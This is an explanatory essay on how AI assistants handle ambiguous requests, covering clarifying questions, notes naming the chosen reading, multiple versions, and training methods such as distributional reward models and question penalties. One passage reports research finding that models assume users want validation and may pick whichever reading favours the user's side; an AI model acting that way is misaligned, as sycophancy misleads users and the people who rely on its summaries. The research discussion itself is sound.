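Expressing doubt seems to have the opposite effect on users from asking a question. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but…", could make people rely less on a model's answers. Both questions and hedges reveal that the assistant lacks information, but a question lets the user supply it, and she may then feel that the uncertainty is gone.

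### Asking about subjective descriptions

Holter and colleagues' system, AttriFy, comes closer to the problem of divergent terms. A user describes a quality she values in essays, such as originality, and the system helps her turn it into something a computer can measure. It decides when to ask by using the estimate of how many readings a description allows, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- At 65 or above, it asks a clarifying question and proposes nothing yet.
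- Between 30 and 65, it proposes ways of measuring the quality, then asks a question once the user has reviewed them.
- At 30 or below, it proposes measures and invites the user to add something or change the topic.

Holter and colleagues set these thresholds using people's ratings. A score of 65 roughly matches descriptions that people rated at least 4 out of 5 for openness to interpretation, and 30 matches those rated 1. In their example, a teacher says an essay should "take a clear stance", which scores 58. The system proposes looking for a thesis sentence in the first paragraph, then asks whether the essay must keep to its position throughout. The thresholds, like the entropy in Intent-Sim, don't account for how bad a misreading would be.

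The researchers compared AttriFy with a plain chatbot by having 32 participants use each tool for 15 minutes. The chatbot could generate the same kinds of measures and displayed the results in the same table and graph, but it proposed new measures at every step. AttriFy made fewer rounds of proposals (5.2 on average, against 8.7), and participants using it ended up with fewer accepted measures (7.8 against 10.2) and fewer near-duplicates among them.

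Holter and colleagues found no significant difference between AttriFy and the chatbot in how well participants felt they could express what they meant, how much control they felt they had, or how much effort the work took. For a similar task, 12 participants said they would choose AttriFy, 16 would choose the chatbot and 4 had no preference. Of the 28 who chose one, 20 picked the tool they had used second, so practice may have mattered more than design.

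This result is weak evidence against asking questions, because the chatbot asked them too. One participant said "voice" finally made sense when the chatbot broke it into parts such as sensory detail and vulnerability. The study compared two ways of timing questions, and with 32 participants it could have missed a modest difference.

Some of the comments show how questions about a subjective word can go wrong. AttriFy kept asking one participant whether they preferred ambiguity or a story with no loose ends, which didn't interest them at all. It repeatedly asked another how to tell that an essay was good, and they felt they were meeting its "fundamental absence of taste". People can often recognise a good essay or a professional email without being able to give a rule for it.

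More conversation did not reliably make descriptions clearer, either. Within a topic, the estimated number of readings rose after 46% of replies and fell after 48%. As one participant explained "strong reasoning" in more detail, adding empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and the integration of findings, the score rose from 39 to 62. Each detail gave the system more information about what the participant valued but also raised new questions, such as what counts as integrating a finding. An assistant that keeps asking until a word has only one reading might never start writing.

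Participants also accepted measures that probably didn't work. They approved 88% of AttriFy's proposals and 91% of the chatbot's. When the researchers ran the measures on 200 essays, 38% of the measures scored more than half the essays zero. A zero can be correct, since many essays may lack the quality being measured, but Holter and colleagues conclude that acceptance alone can't show that a measure captures what the user meant. Similarly, when a word means different things to different people, a user's "yes, that's fine" is only modest evidence that the assistant understands the word as she does.

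### Differences between users

Averages like these may hide large differences between people. One difference that seems relevant is tolerance of ambiguity, which psychologists measure as a personality trait. Budner, who published a widely used scale in 1962, defined intolerance of ambiguity as a tendency to see ambiguous situations as threatening, and tolerance as a tendency to see them as desirable. On his scale, people rate how much they agree with 16 statements, one of which is roughly that an expert who can't give a definite answer probably doesn't know much. Answers to the statements are only weakly correlated, and later researchers, including McLain in 1993, designed more consistent scales.

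Budner's statement about experts suggests that people with little tolerance of ambiguity would think less of an assistant that hedges. Their reaction to questions is harder to predict. A question draws attention to an ambiguity but also gives them a chance to resolve it, so the same person might find it either unsettling or reassuring. They might be happiest with confident guesses, even if those guesses were often wrong.

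Need for cognition, a tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, could also affect how users respond. Cacioppo and Petty published a scale for it in 1982. A user who scores high might keep checking an assistant's work after answering its questions, while one who scores low might welcome a reason to stop checking.

Zheng and colleagues measured neither trait, but their results suggest that people differ. In the group without questions, the share of responses each participant accepted had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Because each person judged only three responses, chance alone would produce about 28. Real differences between people could therefore account for a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, though some of this may reflect the scenarios each person got. Describing oneself as careful evidently offered little protection, since 143 of the 180 participants said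 they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

To test whether either trait matters, researchers could have people fill in the scales and then randomly assign them to an assistant that asks, hedges or guesses. In everyday use, an assistant can observe how a user treats its questions rather than start with a personality test. Zou, Sun and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a search user would click on a clarifying question. It was right 75.5% of the time, against about 50% for always giving the same prediction. When the researchers withheld how long the user's mouse had hovered over earlier questions, accuracy fell to 51.7%. A user's reaction to the last question may therefore help predict whether she will answer the next one, although it doesn't show whether answering would help her.

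## Telling the user which reading was chosen

An assistant that guesses silently doesn't tell the user what it assumed. Su and Cardie point out that a hidden assumption can misrepresent what she wanted and carry the error into later decisions. Without stopping to wait for an answer, an assistant can tell her which reading it used or show her what other readings would have given her.

### Notes, versions and controls

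The shortest way to expose a choice is a one-line note. The assistant writes the formal email to Dana and adds:

> I've made this formal, with "Dear Ms Reyes" as the greeting. I can also make it short and direct, or friendlier.

The assistant can also write formal, brief and warm versions of the email, labeled "Formal", "Direct" and "Friendly". Or it can write a single draft with controls above it. For the formal email, a menu is set to "formal" and also offers "direct" and "friendly", and a length setting shows 17 words. When the user changes a setting, the assistant rewrites the email.

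A note saying which reading was chosen is quickest to read, but the user has to imagine the friendlier email. Labelled versions let her compare finished texts, and controls let her create versions in between.

Telling the user which reading was chosen differs from hedging, which reports doubt without naming a reading. If the assistant writes "This may not be quite the tone you were after", the user doesn't learn what tone it aimed for or what other tones she could ask for. An assistant can also name its reading when it is confident. For example, if it is 90% sure that she wants a formal email, it can still mention that it made the email formal.

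### Why exposure might help where nobody would ask

The case for exposing the choice rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users often don't know that other people read the word differently.
2. Naming the reading shows them that there was a choice.
3. Correcting a draft takes less effort than specifying the reading in advance.
4. Therefore, exposing the choice helps even when neither the user nor the assistant would have thought a question necessary.

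The first premise has good support, since Marti and colleagues found that people expect others to agree with them even when almost nobody does. The conclusion also appeals to developers, because an assistant only has to describe its own output to write "I've made this formal", whereas it has to detect that people disagree about a word before it can ask a good question.

An assistant asked to make an email "professional" has to decide how formal to make it, but it also makes many other choices, such as spelling and sentence length, and can't list them all. It needs a reason to mention formality. An assistant that thinks "professional" simply means formal may write "I've made this professional", which doesn't help a user who meant something else.

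### Whether users read the note

The second premise fails if the user skips the note. The closest evidence is about factual corrections. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers read model replies to a student who wanted search terms for an exam topic but had stated something false. They rated the accuracy of the false statement before and after reading each reply.

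When the model said plainly that the statement was wrong, English and German speakers' ratings shifted towards "inaccurate". Afterwards, though, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. When the model only hinted at the error, both groups rated it inaccurate 29% of the time, and their ratings didn't change reliably. Chinese speakers responded reliably only when the model first affirmed the statement and then hinted at the error, which the researchers hadn't expected.

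Corrections were easy to miss because replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, with the correction in two or three of them, and participants had to pick out search terms as they read. A note above a two-line email is much harder to overlook. Some participants may also have read the correction and not believed it, but a user has little reason to doubt an assistant that says it wrote formally. The study still suggests that a note should be plain, and in a long document the note probably belongs at the top.

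The share of users who read the note matters a lot. In the earlier example, half of users wanted something other than a formal email. Guessing with a note had an expected loss of 2.5, asking had 3 and guessing silently had 5. Users who skip the note are in the same position as users who never got one, so if a share *s* of users read it, the average loss is

2.5*s* + 5(1 − *s*).

This is below 3 only if more than 80% of users read the note. A question has the advantage that the user can't get her email without noticing it.

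### Numbers beside words

A user may still misunderstand the note, because "formal" also means different things to different people. Climate reports have had the same problem with probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave terms such as "very likely" official numerical ranges and listed them in an appendix.

Budescu and colleagues tested how people understood these terms, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people took the terms for high probabilities to mean lower ones than the IPCC intended, and the terms for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Giving people the table reduced the inconsistency only slightly, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Budescu and colleagues also tried printing the range beside the word in the sentence,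 which made readers' interpretations more consistent with the official meanings.

Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three for "likely": 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. An event with a 95% probability is "likely" by the IPCC's definition but not by NATO's. A reader who knows one definition may apply it to a report that uses another.

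An assistant should explain its reading next to the output. Like the IPCC's appendix, a help page that defines "short" as about 80 words is separate from the text it explains, and users may never open it. A note such as "I kept this to about 80 words" is clear without a table. Inventing a number for "professional" would not help. Wintle and colleagues note that people often choose words over numbers to avoid false precision, and "formality: 7 out of 10" would be falsely precise. Quoting the greeting the assistant used would be more informative.

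The analogy is limited because readers of a climate report only need to understand what its authors meant, while a user who understands the assistant's reading may still want a different one.

### Several interpretations in one response

Labelled answers for each reading depend less on the wording of a note, because the user can see the alternatives. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to produce up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. One request was to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model should write two database queries and explain which reading each one follows.

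They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The training data contained the valid answers to each request but no written interpretations. The scoring procedure pairs each of the model's answers with at most one valid answer, so repeating an answer earns nothing extra. The reward then depends on the kind of request:

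- **Ambiguous requests:** the number of valid answers found, divided by the number that exist (recall).
- **Clear requests:** the number of valid answers found, divided by the number the model gave (precision).

If the model finds only one of the two film queries, its reward is 1/2. If a request has one valid answer and the model gives that answer plus a needless alternative, its reward is also 1/2. For questions without an exact answer, partial overlap in wording earns partial credit.

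The researchers used questions about short passages, from Abg-CoQA, and database requests, from Ambrosia. They also tested the Ambrosia-trained model on AmbiQT, a set of database requests it hadn't seen in training. The table compares the trained four-billion-parameter model with models that only received instructions to look for several interpretations.

| Test and model | Ambiguous requests with every valid answer found | Answers that were valid, ambiguous requests | Answers that were valid, clear requests |
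| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abg-CoQA, same model untrained | 45.5% | 42.7% | 40.6% |
| Abg-CoQA, trained | 61.0% | 53.5% | 40.7% |
| Ambrosia, same model untrained | 3.8% | 30.8% | 18.8% |
| Ambrosia, GPT-5.4 at high effort | 16.0% | 45.7% | 53.8% |
| Ambrosia, trained | 74.1% | 77.5% | 74.7% |
| AmbiQT, same model untrained | 9.3% | 27.2% | – |
| AmbiQT, trained on Ambrosia | 49.1% | 58.2% | – |

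Training helped the model find more interpretations, and the mix of examples mattered. The training data had three ambiguous requests for every clear one. When the data was left unbalanced, with mostly clear requests, the model found every valid answer for only 9.2% of the ambiguous requests in Ambrosia.

The trained model is weak on clear questions about passages. It usually included the right answer, but fewer than half of its answers were valid, which implies that it gave more than two answers on average to a question that had one. The reward for ambiguous requests may contribute to the problem, because it doesn't penalise extra answers. Saparina and Lapata consider extra interpretations preferable to a silent wrong guess in safety-critical uses. That argument is less convincing for everyday writing, where a user who asked a clear question has to read past the extra answers.

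Human annotators judged that an interpretation matched its answer in 90% of cases for passages and 92% for database requests. In the rest, a user could pick the right interpretation and get an answer that doesn't match it.

Saparina and Lapata also compared their method with asking open-ended clarifying questions, using a language model to simulate the users' replies. The best version of the questioning procedure found every valid answer for 63.4% of Ambrosia's ambiguous requests, compared with 74.1% for listing the interpretations. However, they hadn't trained the model to ask questions, and some failures came from the simulated user overlooking a possible reply. They didn't test which format people prefer, but the annotators in Lee and colleagues' study more often preferred a question to a list. Saparina and Lapata suggest combining the two by offering the interpretations as multiple-choice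 options with room for another answer.

The method is harder to apply to "professional". A database request in Ambrosia has at most three valid answers, and running the queries shows which ones are the same. In the researchers' film example, four of the model's five interpretations expressed the same logic. Three emails labelled "formal", "polished" and "businesslike" could be just as redundant, but no program can prove that they are.

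### Controls that replace vague words

The third premise was that correcting a draft is easier than specifying a reading in advance. *CoPrompter* (Joshi, Shahid and colleagues, 2024), an early tool for people who write long prompts for commercial products, shows why specifying a reading in advance is hard. It splits a prompt into single requirements, turns each into a question for checking the output, and marks the requirement as subjective or objective. For subjective requirements, it shows several interpretations, with a good and a bad example of each. A "concise summary", for instance, might mean two or three lines or ten to fifteen. Advice that is "easy to remember" might use simple language or a device such as the 50/30/20 budgeting rule.

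Eight prompt engineers tried the tool and rated its usability 81 out of 100 on average, while typical software scores about 68. The study had no comparison tool, so it can't show whether seeing the interpretations led to better prompts. But the participants often found new requirements when they saw the list, and again when they read the outputs. One began by checking whether an article would engage photographers of all ages. After reading some articles, the participant instead checked whether the article explained the app's relevance to older photographers and mentioned features that would attract younger ones.

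Newer systems let users adjust the draft itself. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns words in a prompt into controls, with a slider for "funny", a counter for "3 paragraphs" and a menu for the intended audience. Twelve people used both the controls and an ordinary chat to reproduce target texts, each with four required qualities. On average, they achieved 3.61 of the four with the controls and 3.31 with chat. One participant had trouble with words of degree in chat, where asking for a shorter text cut it to 20% of its length when they had wanted 50%.

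A slider suits "short" because users disagree about how short a text should be, but it can hide a disagreement about what a word means. If a slider for "professional" only changes how formal an email is, a user who takes the word to mean "brief" can't use it to get the email she wants. She needs to choose from a menu of readings first, and then perhaps use a slider for the one she chose. Even users who accept the slider's meaning have to learn its scale. One participant in the study pushed such sliders to the maximum to find the limit, and only then understood the middle settings.

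In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) look for controls that the user hasn't named. Their system has a model write 30 drafts for the same prompt and records the model's internal activity for each. It then finds the few directions in which this activity varies most. A second model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the direction, and this name becomes a slider's label. For a message celebrating a product launch, the sliders were "formality", "enthusiasm" and "tone".

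In a study with 16 people, revising a text took 3.2 minutes on average with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with written instructions. Participants felt about equally successful with both. All of them agreed that the sliders controlled things they wanted to change, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes. This supports the third premise, though the system had already suggested the changes when participants guessed what they would have done without it. Some may have wanted the changes only after seeing the sliders.

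Although corrections were easy to make, half of the participants would still rather use written instructions for their own writing, and some valued the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted. In Zhang and colleagues' study, eight of the twelve participants also preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. The email to Dana is probably one of those, so a note may be enough.

Sliders based on a model's own drafts can also miss a reading that the model never uses. If all 30 emails are formal, the system may offer degrees of formality and nothing brief. When Saparina and Lapata had their untrained model answer each ambiguous database request ten times, it never produced all the valid answers to any of them. Mallavarapu and Gu let users add their own slider, but users have to know what is missing to do so. Similarly, users of Holter and colleagues' system can accept or reject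 the measures it proposes but may not notice one it failed to propose.

### "A balanced summary"

Saparina and Lapata relate their method to "Overton pluralism", a term from Sorensen and colleagues (2024) for when a model gives the range of reasonable answers in one response. Sorensen and colleagues also describe "distributional pluralism", where a model gives different answers on different occasions, in proportion to how many people hold them.

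Showing several versions of an email follows the same idea, but in a political summary, covering different opinions is not the same as covering different readings of the request. Suppose a user asks for a balanced 200-word summary of a council's plan to close a shopping street to cars. The council expects no loss of trade, and the shopkeepers expect a large one. Eight of ten studies of similar closures found no loss, but 70% of residents agree with the shopkeepers.

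| Reading of "balanced" | Words for the council's case | Words for the shopkeepers' case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal space | 100 | 100 |
| Space in proportion to the studies | 160 | 40 |
| Space in proportion to public support | 60 | 140 |

All three summaries include both opinions about the street, so each could satisfy Overton pluralism. But the user still wouldn't know which reading of "balanced" the assistant had used.

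If she supports the shopkeepers, showing her all three also lets her choose the version that gives them the most space and send it to her neighbours as a balanced summary. They won't see the other versions or the note. Dana doesn't need to know how the assistant read "professional", but people who rely on a balanced summary need to know what kind of balance it has, so the explanation belongs in the summary itself.

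The wording of the note can also favour one side. "Weighted by the evidence" sounds better than "equal space", and the shopkeepers may object that the studies covered very different towns. It is fairer to write "This summary gives each side equal space. Eight of ten studies of similar closures found no loss of trade." Readers can then check both statements and judge the studies. Giving each side equal space and stating the evidence seems the best default here, because it gives users who care about the evidence much of what they want.

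An equal split between two sides would leave out a resident who wants to close the street only at weekends. Studies of trade can't show how much a quiet street is worth. Someone still has to decide which positions are reasonable enough to include, and a one-line note can't list every one the assistant omitted.

The assistant may also have made an assumption about the user that it doesn't mention. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that models tend to assume users want validation, even though users often expect objective information. An assistant that makes this assumption could choose whichever reading favours the user's side. The researchers prompted models to state such assumptions, and a developer could do the same to check why an assistant chose a reading.

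### The costs of exposing the choice

Extra versions take time to read. The direct and friendly emails to Dana total 31 words, which take about eight seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a loss of 0.8 in the earlier units of ten seconds. A note has an expected loss of 2.5, so showing all three emails is better unless the user takes more than 17 seconds to choose. For a 300-word summary, two extra versions take two and a half minutes to read, a loss of 15, so the note is far better.

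Offering several versions also makes the user choose. If she has no particular meaning in mind, she may not want to decide between three good emails, and may simply take the first. An assistant can make this easier by recommending one version and showing the others only if she asks. It should leave out any version that hardly differs from the rest.

When another program uses the output, a note about the chosen reading can cause an error. For example, a shop's website may publish "I've made this playful, but I can make it more formal" along with the product description. The developer can put the note in a separate field, which the website ignores and staff can read later. Saparina and Lapata's format makes this easier because it separates each interpretation from its answer. But staff won't read thousands of notes, so the developer should choose the reading when writing the prompt. A tool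 like CoPrompter is most useful at that point, since one decision then covers every description.

A note can't undo an irreversible act, but the assistant could announce its reading and wait ten minutes before sending Dana the email. Suppose a wrong email means a loss of 100, "formal" has a 50% chance of being the right reading, and the user has a 70% chance of seeing the announcement in time. The expected loss is then about 17, compared with 3 for asking first. Announcing would be better only if the user's chance of seeing it in time were at least about 99%.

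## Training an assistant in each policy

Ordinary preference training encourages an assistant to guess silently. A rater may have to choose between a finished, formal email to Dana and a question about whether the email should be formal or brief, without seeing the email that the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this is why models so often assume an interpretation instead of asking.

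Automated judges may add to the problem. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a language model score replies to underspecified requests. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while replies that answered several interpretations at once averaged 8.48. Using these scores as a reward would push the assistant towards listing answers rather than asking for clarification.

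Training also tends to treat disagreement between raters as noise. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods assume all the comparisons come from one set of preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the usual method: each rater has a preference, the rating task captures it, and combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true preference. The first assumption is doubtful for anyone who hasn't settled on a meaning for the word, and the third is false if two raters want different emails.

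### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at two collections of ratings, mostly of replies to real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the replies in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. Raters preferred different replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight.

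The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and noted the causes. One disagreement could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long or detailed the reply is | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the reply assumes | 10% | 10% |
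| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Most of the other causes concerned refusals. Raters seem to differ on length and assumed expertise, which are what users have in mind when they ask for something "short" or "simple". But many of the requests didn't contain such a word, so the table shows how tastes differ when a request leaves length open, which is related to how people read "short" but isn't the same thing.

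Reward models largely failed to distinguish these disagreements from agreement. One model, trained on the raters' combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed which was better, 0.86 apart when most called them equal, and 1.34 apart when raters strongly preferred opposite replies. An assistant trained on these scores learns to favour one side of a split almost as firmly as it favours a reply that everyone likes. Training the reward model on every rater's label instead of the combined ones did not help it distinguish the two cases.

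### Training a default

To train a population default, a developer needs judgments about the word from people who resemble the assistant's users. It is better to ask them which of several finished emails are professional than which they like best, because someone can like a warm email without considering it professional. The developer also has to choose a rating scale and decide how to handle disagreement between raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which these choices changed how a trained model behaved.

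The training signal should preserve the spread of opinion. A distributional reward model does this by predicting a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. Suppose five people rate how professional two emails are. The formal one gets 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the warm one gets 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3.4, so an ordinary reward model that fitted these ratings perfectly would give them the same score, although two of the five people would reject the formal one.

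Zhang, Wang and colleagues built two kinds of distributional model. One predicts the share of raters who would give a reply each score from 1 to 5. Multiplying the share for 1 by the share for 5 measures how divisive the reply is, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the formal email and 0 for the warm one. The other kind of model predicts a mean and a variance for each reply.

The researchers checked how often each model ranked a pair of replies that strongly divided raters as more divisive than a pair that didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ordinary reward models were right 40–49% of the time, the mean-and-variance model 58–62%, and the model that predicts shares 65%. The new models were about as good as ordinary ones at picking the reply that raters preferred, so a developer loses little by using them. But 65% is too low for the assistant to decide from this signal alone whether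 to ask what a word means.

Two later papers address weaknesses of the mean-and-variance approach. One weakness is that comparisons don't fully determine the two numbers. If 69% of people prefer one email, the model can fit this with a small difference in quality and a small spread of opinion, or with both twice as large. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tries to fix this by adding coarse quality labels. The other weakness is that a mean and variance can't represent two separate camps. For the formal email, a bell curve would peak around 3.4, a score that nobody gave. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict several peaks, and it did so more often for examples on which people disagreed more.

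Even with a perfect distribution, the developer still has to choose the default. A developer who wants to delight as many users as possible would pick the formal email, while one who wants nobody to reject the result would pick the warm one. Training the assistant on only the mean discards the information about disagreement again, and the assistant will drift towards broadly acceptable outputs, much as it does under the Borda count.

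### Training inference from context

An assistant that infers the intended meaning of a word needs a reward that depends on the situation or the user. The reward model scores each output using both the request and some context, such as the recipient, the user's past edits or a description of her preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite Pitis and colleagues (2024) as an example of this use of context.

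To train a reward model to use context, the data needs cases where the context changes which response raters prefer. If raters choose the formal version of an email to Dana in every situation they are shown, the model can predict their choices without using the context. A more useful data set would show them the same two versions in situations that reverse their choice, for example when Dana is a new client and when she is a close colleague who reads email on her phone.

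When two users make different choices in the same situation, the reward model needs data on who made each choice. Some methods use raters' demographics or group membership. Others learn a position for each rater in a shared space of preferences, so the model can place a new user after only a few choices. However, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that many data sets don't record who made each choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on such methods relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers chose. Good results in that work therefore don't show that the methods can find real disagreements.

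Personal data also helps some people much more than others. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* trained a model on a few of the scores that one expert had given to business proposals, and the share of new proposals on which the model exactly matched that expert's score rose from 9% to 46%. For another expert, the share stayed at 34%. The first expert's judgments had been further from the model's own, so there was more room for improvement.

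The most likely failure is that the model learns a shortcut. If most of the users in the training data who made grammatical mistakes were children, the reward model could learn to give higher scores to explanations written for children even when the user is an adult learning English. Letting users correct the model's inferences helps. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this during training by penalising estimates that differ from the preferences a user has confirmed in words, which also reduces the influence of a few unusual choices.

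### Training on what a question leads to

A reward for clarifying questions has to take account of what happens after the user replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi do this for short factual questions:

1. They take a question to which several annotators gave different answers. Each answer stands for a simulated user who expects it.
2. The assistant writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
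3. A second model, which knows what each simulated user expects, writes that user's reply to each clarifying question.
4. A third model reads the exchange and answers.
5. A clarifying question's score is the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, and it wins ties.
6. The researchers train the assistant to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair, using direct preference optimisation.

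For the email, ten simulated users might include five who mean formal, three who mean brief and two who mean friendly. Writing the formal email straight away satisfies five of them. Asking "Formal, brief or friendly?" satisfies all ten if the assistant follows their replies. Asking "When do you need the figures?" satisfies only the five who want a formal email, because the replies don't indicate which tone users want. That question loses because it only ties with writing the email straight away.

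The table shows results for Llama 3, one of the three models in the experiment. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the assistant's answers match the set of answers annotators expected.

| Training | Assistant's turns | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, then trained with an ordinary reward model | 2 | 30.9 |
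| Always asks, then trained on simulated future turns | 2 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated future turns | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Looking ahead clearly produced better questions than the ordinary reward model, but it did much less to teach the assistant when to ask them. With Llama 2, the assistant's decisions to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an assistant that asked equally often but at random.

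Asking also helped on questions with only one accepted answer, raising Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. The simulated user, who knows the answer, may also have raised the score by giving hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it.

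*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a related method by Chen and colleagues, action-based contrastive self-training, which trains a model on pairs that contrast asking with answering at the same point in a conversation. Another related method, CollabLLM (2025), rewards any kind of reply based on its effects on simulated later turns.

Each of these methods requires a way to tell whether the user got what she wanted, though the word need not have one correct meaning. For "professional", a developer could collect the emails that many people accept for the same request, and count a simulated user as satisfied when the output matches those a particular person accepted.

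### The price of a question

If questions are free, an assistant gains by asking whenever there is any chance of a wrong guess. In the method above, only the rule about ties discourages it. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, subtract a price for each question and each word:

reward = accuracy − *α* × (number of questions) − *β* × (words in the final answer),

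where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Asking is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than *α*.

In the first of three example requests, the email to Dana, the most common reading is right for 50% of users. In the second, earlier emails make one reading 90% likely. In the third, the user wants her spelling corrected, and the obvious reading is right 98% of the time. If asking a question always leads to the right output, it raises accuracy by 50, 10 and 2 percentage points, respectively, compared with acting on the most likely reading.

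| Price of a question | Email to Dana | Email with context | Spelling | Average loss to users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ask | Ask | Ask | 3.0 |
| 30 | Ask | Guess | Guess | 1.4 |
| 60 | Guess | Guess | Guess | 2.1 |

The last column uses the invented losses from earlier, 3 for a question and 10 for a misreading, and assumes that the three requests are equally common. Since a question is 30% as bad as a misreading, the right penalty for asking is 30. A penalty of 1 teaches the assistant to ask about spelling. A penalty of 60 teaches it to guess silently and misread half of the users who write to Dana. If most requests were like the one to Dana, a penalty of 60 would be a worse mistake than a penalty of 1, so a developer has to know what users typically ask for as well as how much questions bother them.

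Berant and colleagues include the penalties in the assistant's input, so that one model can ask more when the penalty for questions is low and guess when the user is busy. They generate many simulated conversations per request and train on the sequence of actions that scores best on average across the interpretations. If they trained on the highest-scoring conversations instead, the assistant would learn to guess, because a lucky guess scores higher than asking. With a penalty of 30 for asking, writing a formal email without asking scores 100 if the simulated user wanted one, while asking first scores at most 70. But guessing scores only 50 on average.

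The trained model adjusted its behaviour to the prices, including ones it hadn't seen in training, but models that only received the prices in a prompt did not.

#### When training stops asking too early

In a simpler game, Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested a fixed penalty for each question. A shopper asks something like "What size is that jacket?", and the assistant either names an item or asks about a feature such as its brand. The assistant gains 1 point for naming the correct item, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. With this small penalty, a question that would identify the item is worth asking unless the assistant is already more than 95% sure which one the shopper means.

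Before training, the model asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 74% of the cases that needed one. Most of its questions were sales talk, such as offers to put an item in the cart. GRPO, a common training method, samples several whole conversations for each request and reinforces those that score above average. Every turn in a conversation gets the same credit, so a pointless question is reinforced as much as a useful one in the same conversation. In one of five runs, the assistant stopped asking second questions partway through training. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more.

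The researchers did better by leaving the model that writes questions and answers unchanged and training a small separate model to choose between asking and answering. In cases that needed at least three questions, the small model stopped asking at the right point 83% of the time, compared with 35% for GRPO. Almost all of its decisions followed the simple rule of asking while more than one item is possible. The rule works because the assistant receives a complete list of the items the shopper could mean, and no such list exists for "professional".

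#### A budget instead of a price

A developer may find it easier to say how many questions are acceptable than how many points one should cost. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, set an average number of questions per task and let the price adjust itself. After each batch of conversations,

new price = old price + 0.1 × (average questions − budget),

with a minimum of zero. If the budget is 0.5 and the assistant averages 0.8 questions, the price rises by 0.03. They count each separate question in a message, so that the assistant can't avoid the price by asking five things at once.

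They trained a coding model on programming tasks with parts of the description removed, made vague or contradicted. Ranges in the table cover two training runs.

| Budget per task | Questions asked | Code tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3–71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72–0.78 | 74.8–76.1% |
| 1 | 0.86–1.07 | 76.4–77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked fewer questions than before and wrote better code. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 made it worse than the untrained model, and budgets above 1 did not improve it further. In one task, the description broke off after "return the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, while a trained one asked what the task was.

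Part of the improvement came from better programming skill, since the trained models also did better on tasks where they asked no questions. Every task had a faulty description, so the experiment can't show whether the models would carry out clear requests without asking questions.

#### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. The assistant gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering one directly or for asking about a clear one. To score the question's quality, the researchers use a fixed copy of the model to estimate how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the reward grows with the logarithm of the ratio. If a reply of "brief, please" raised the probability of the right email from 0.3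 to 0.9, they would multiply ln 3, or about 1.1, by 0.3. A reply about the deadline would barely change the probability, so the reward would be close to zero.

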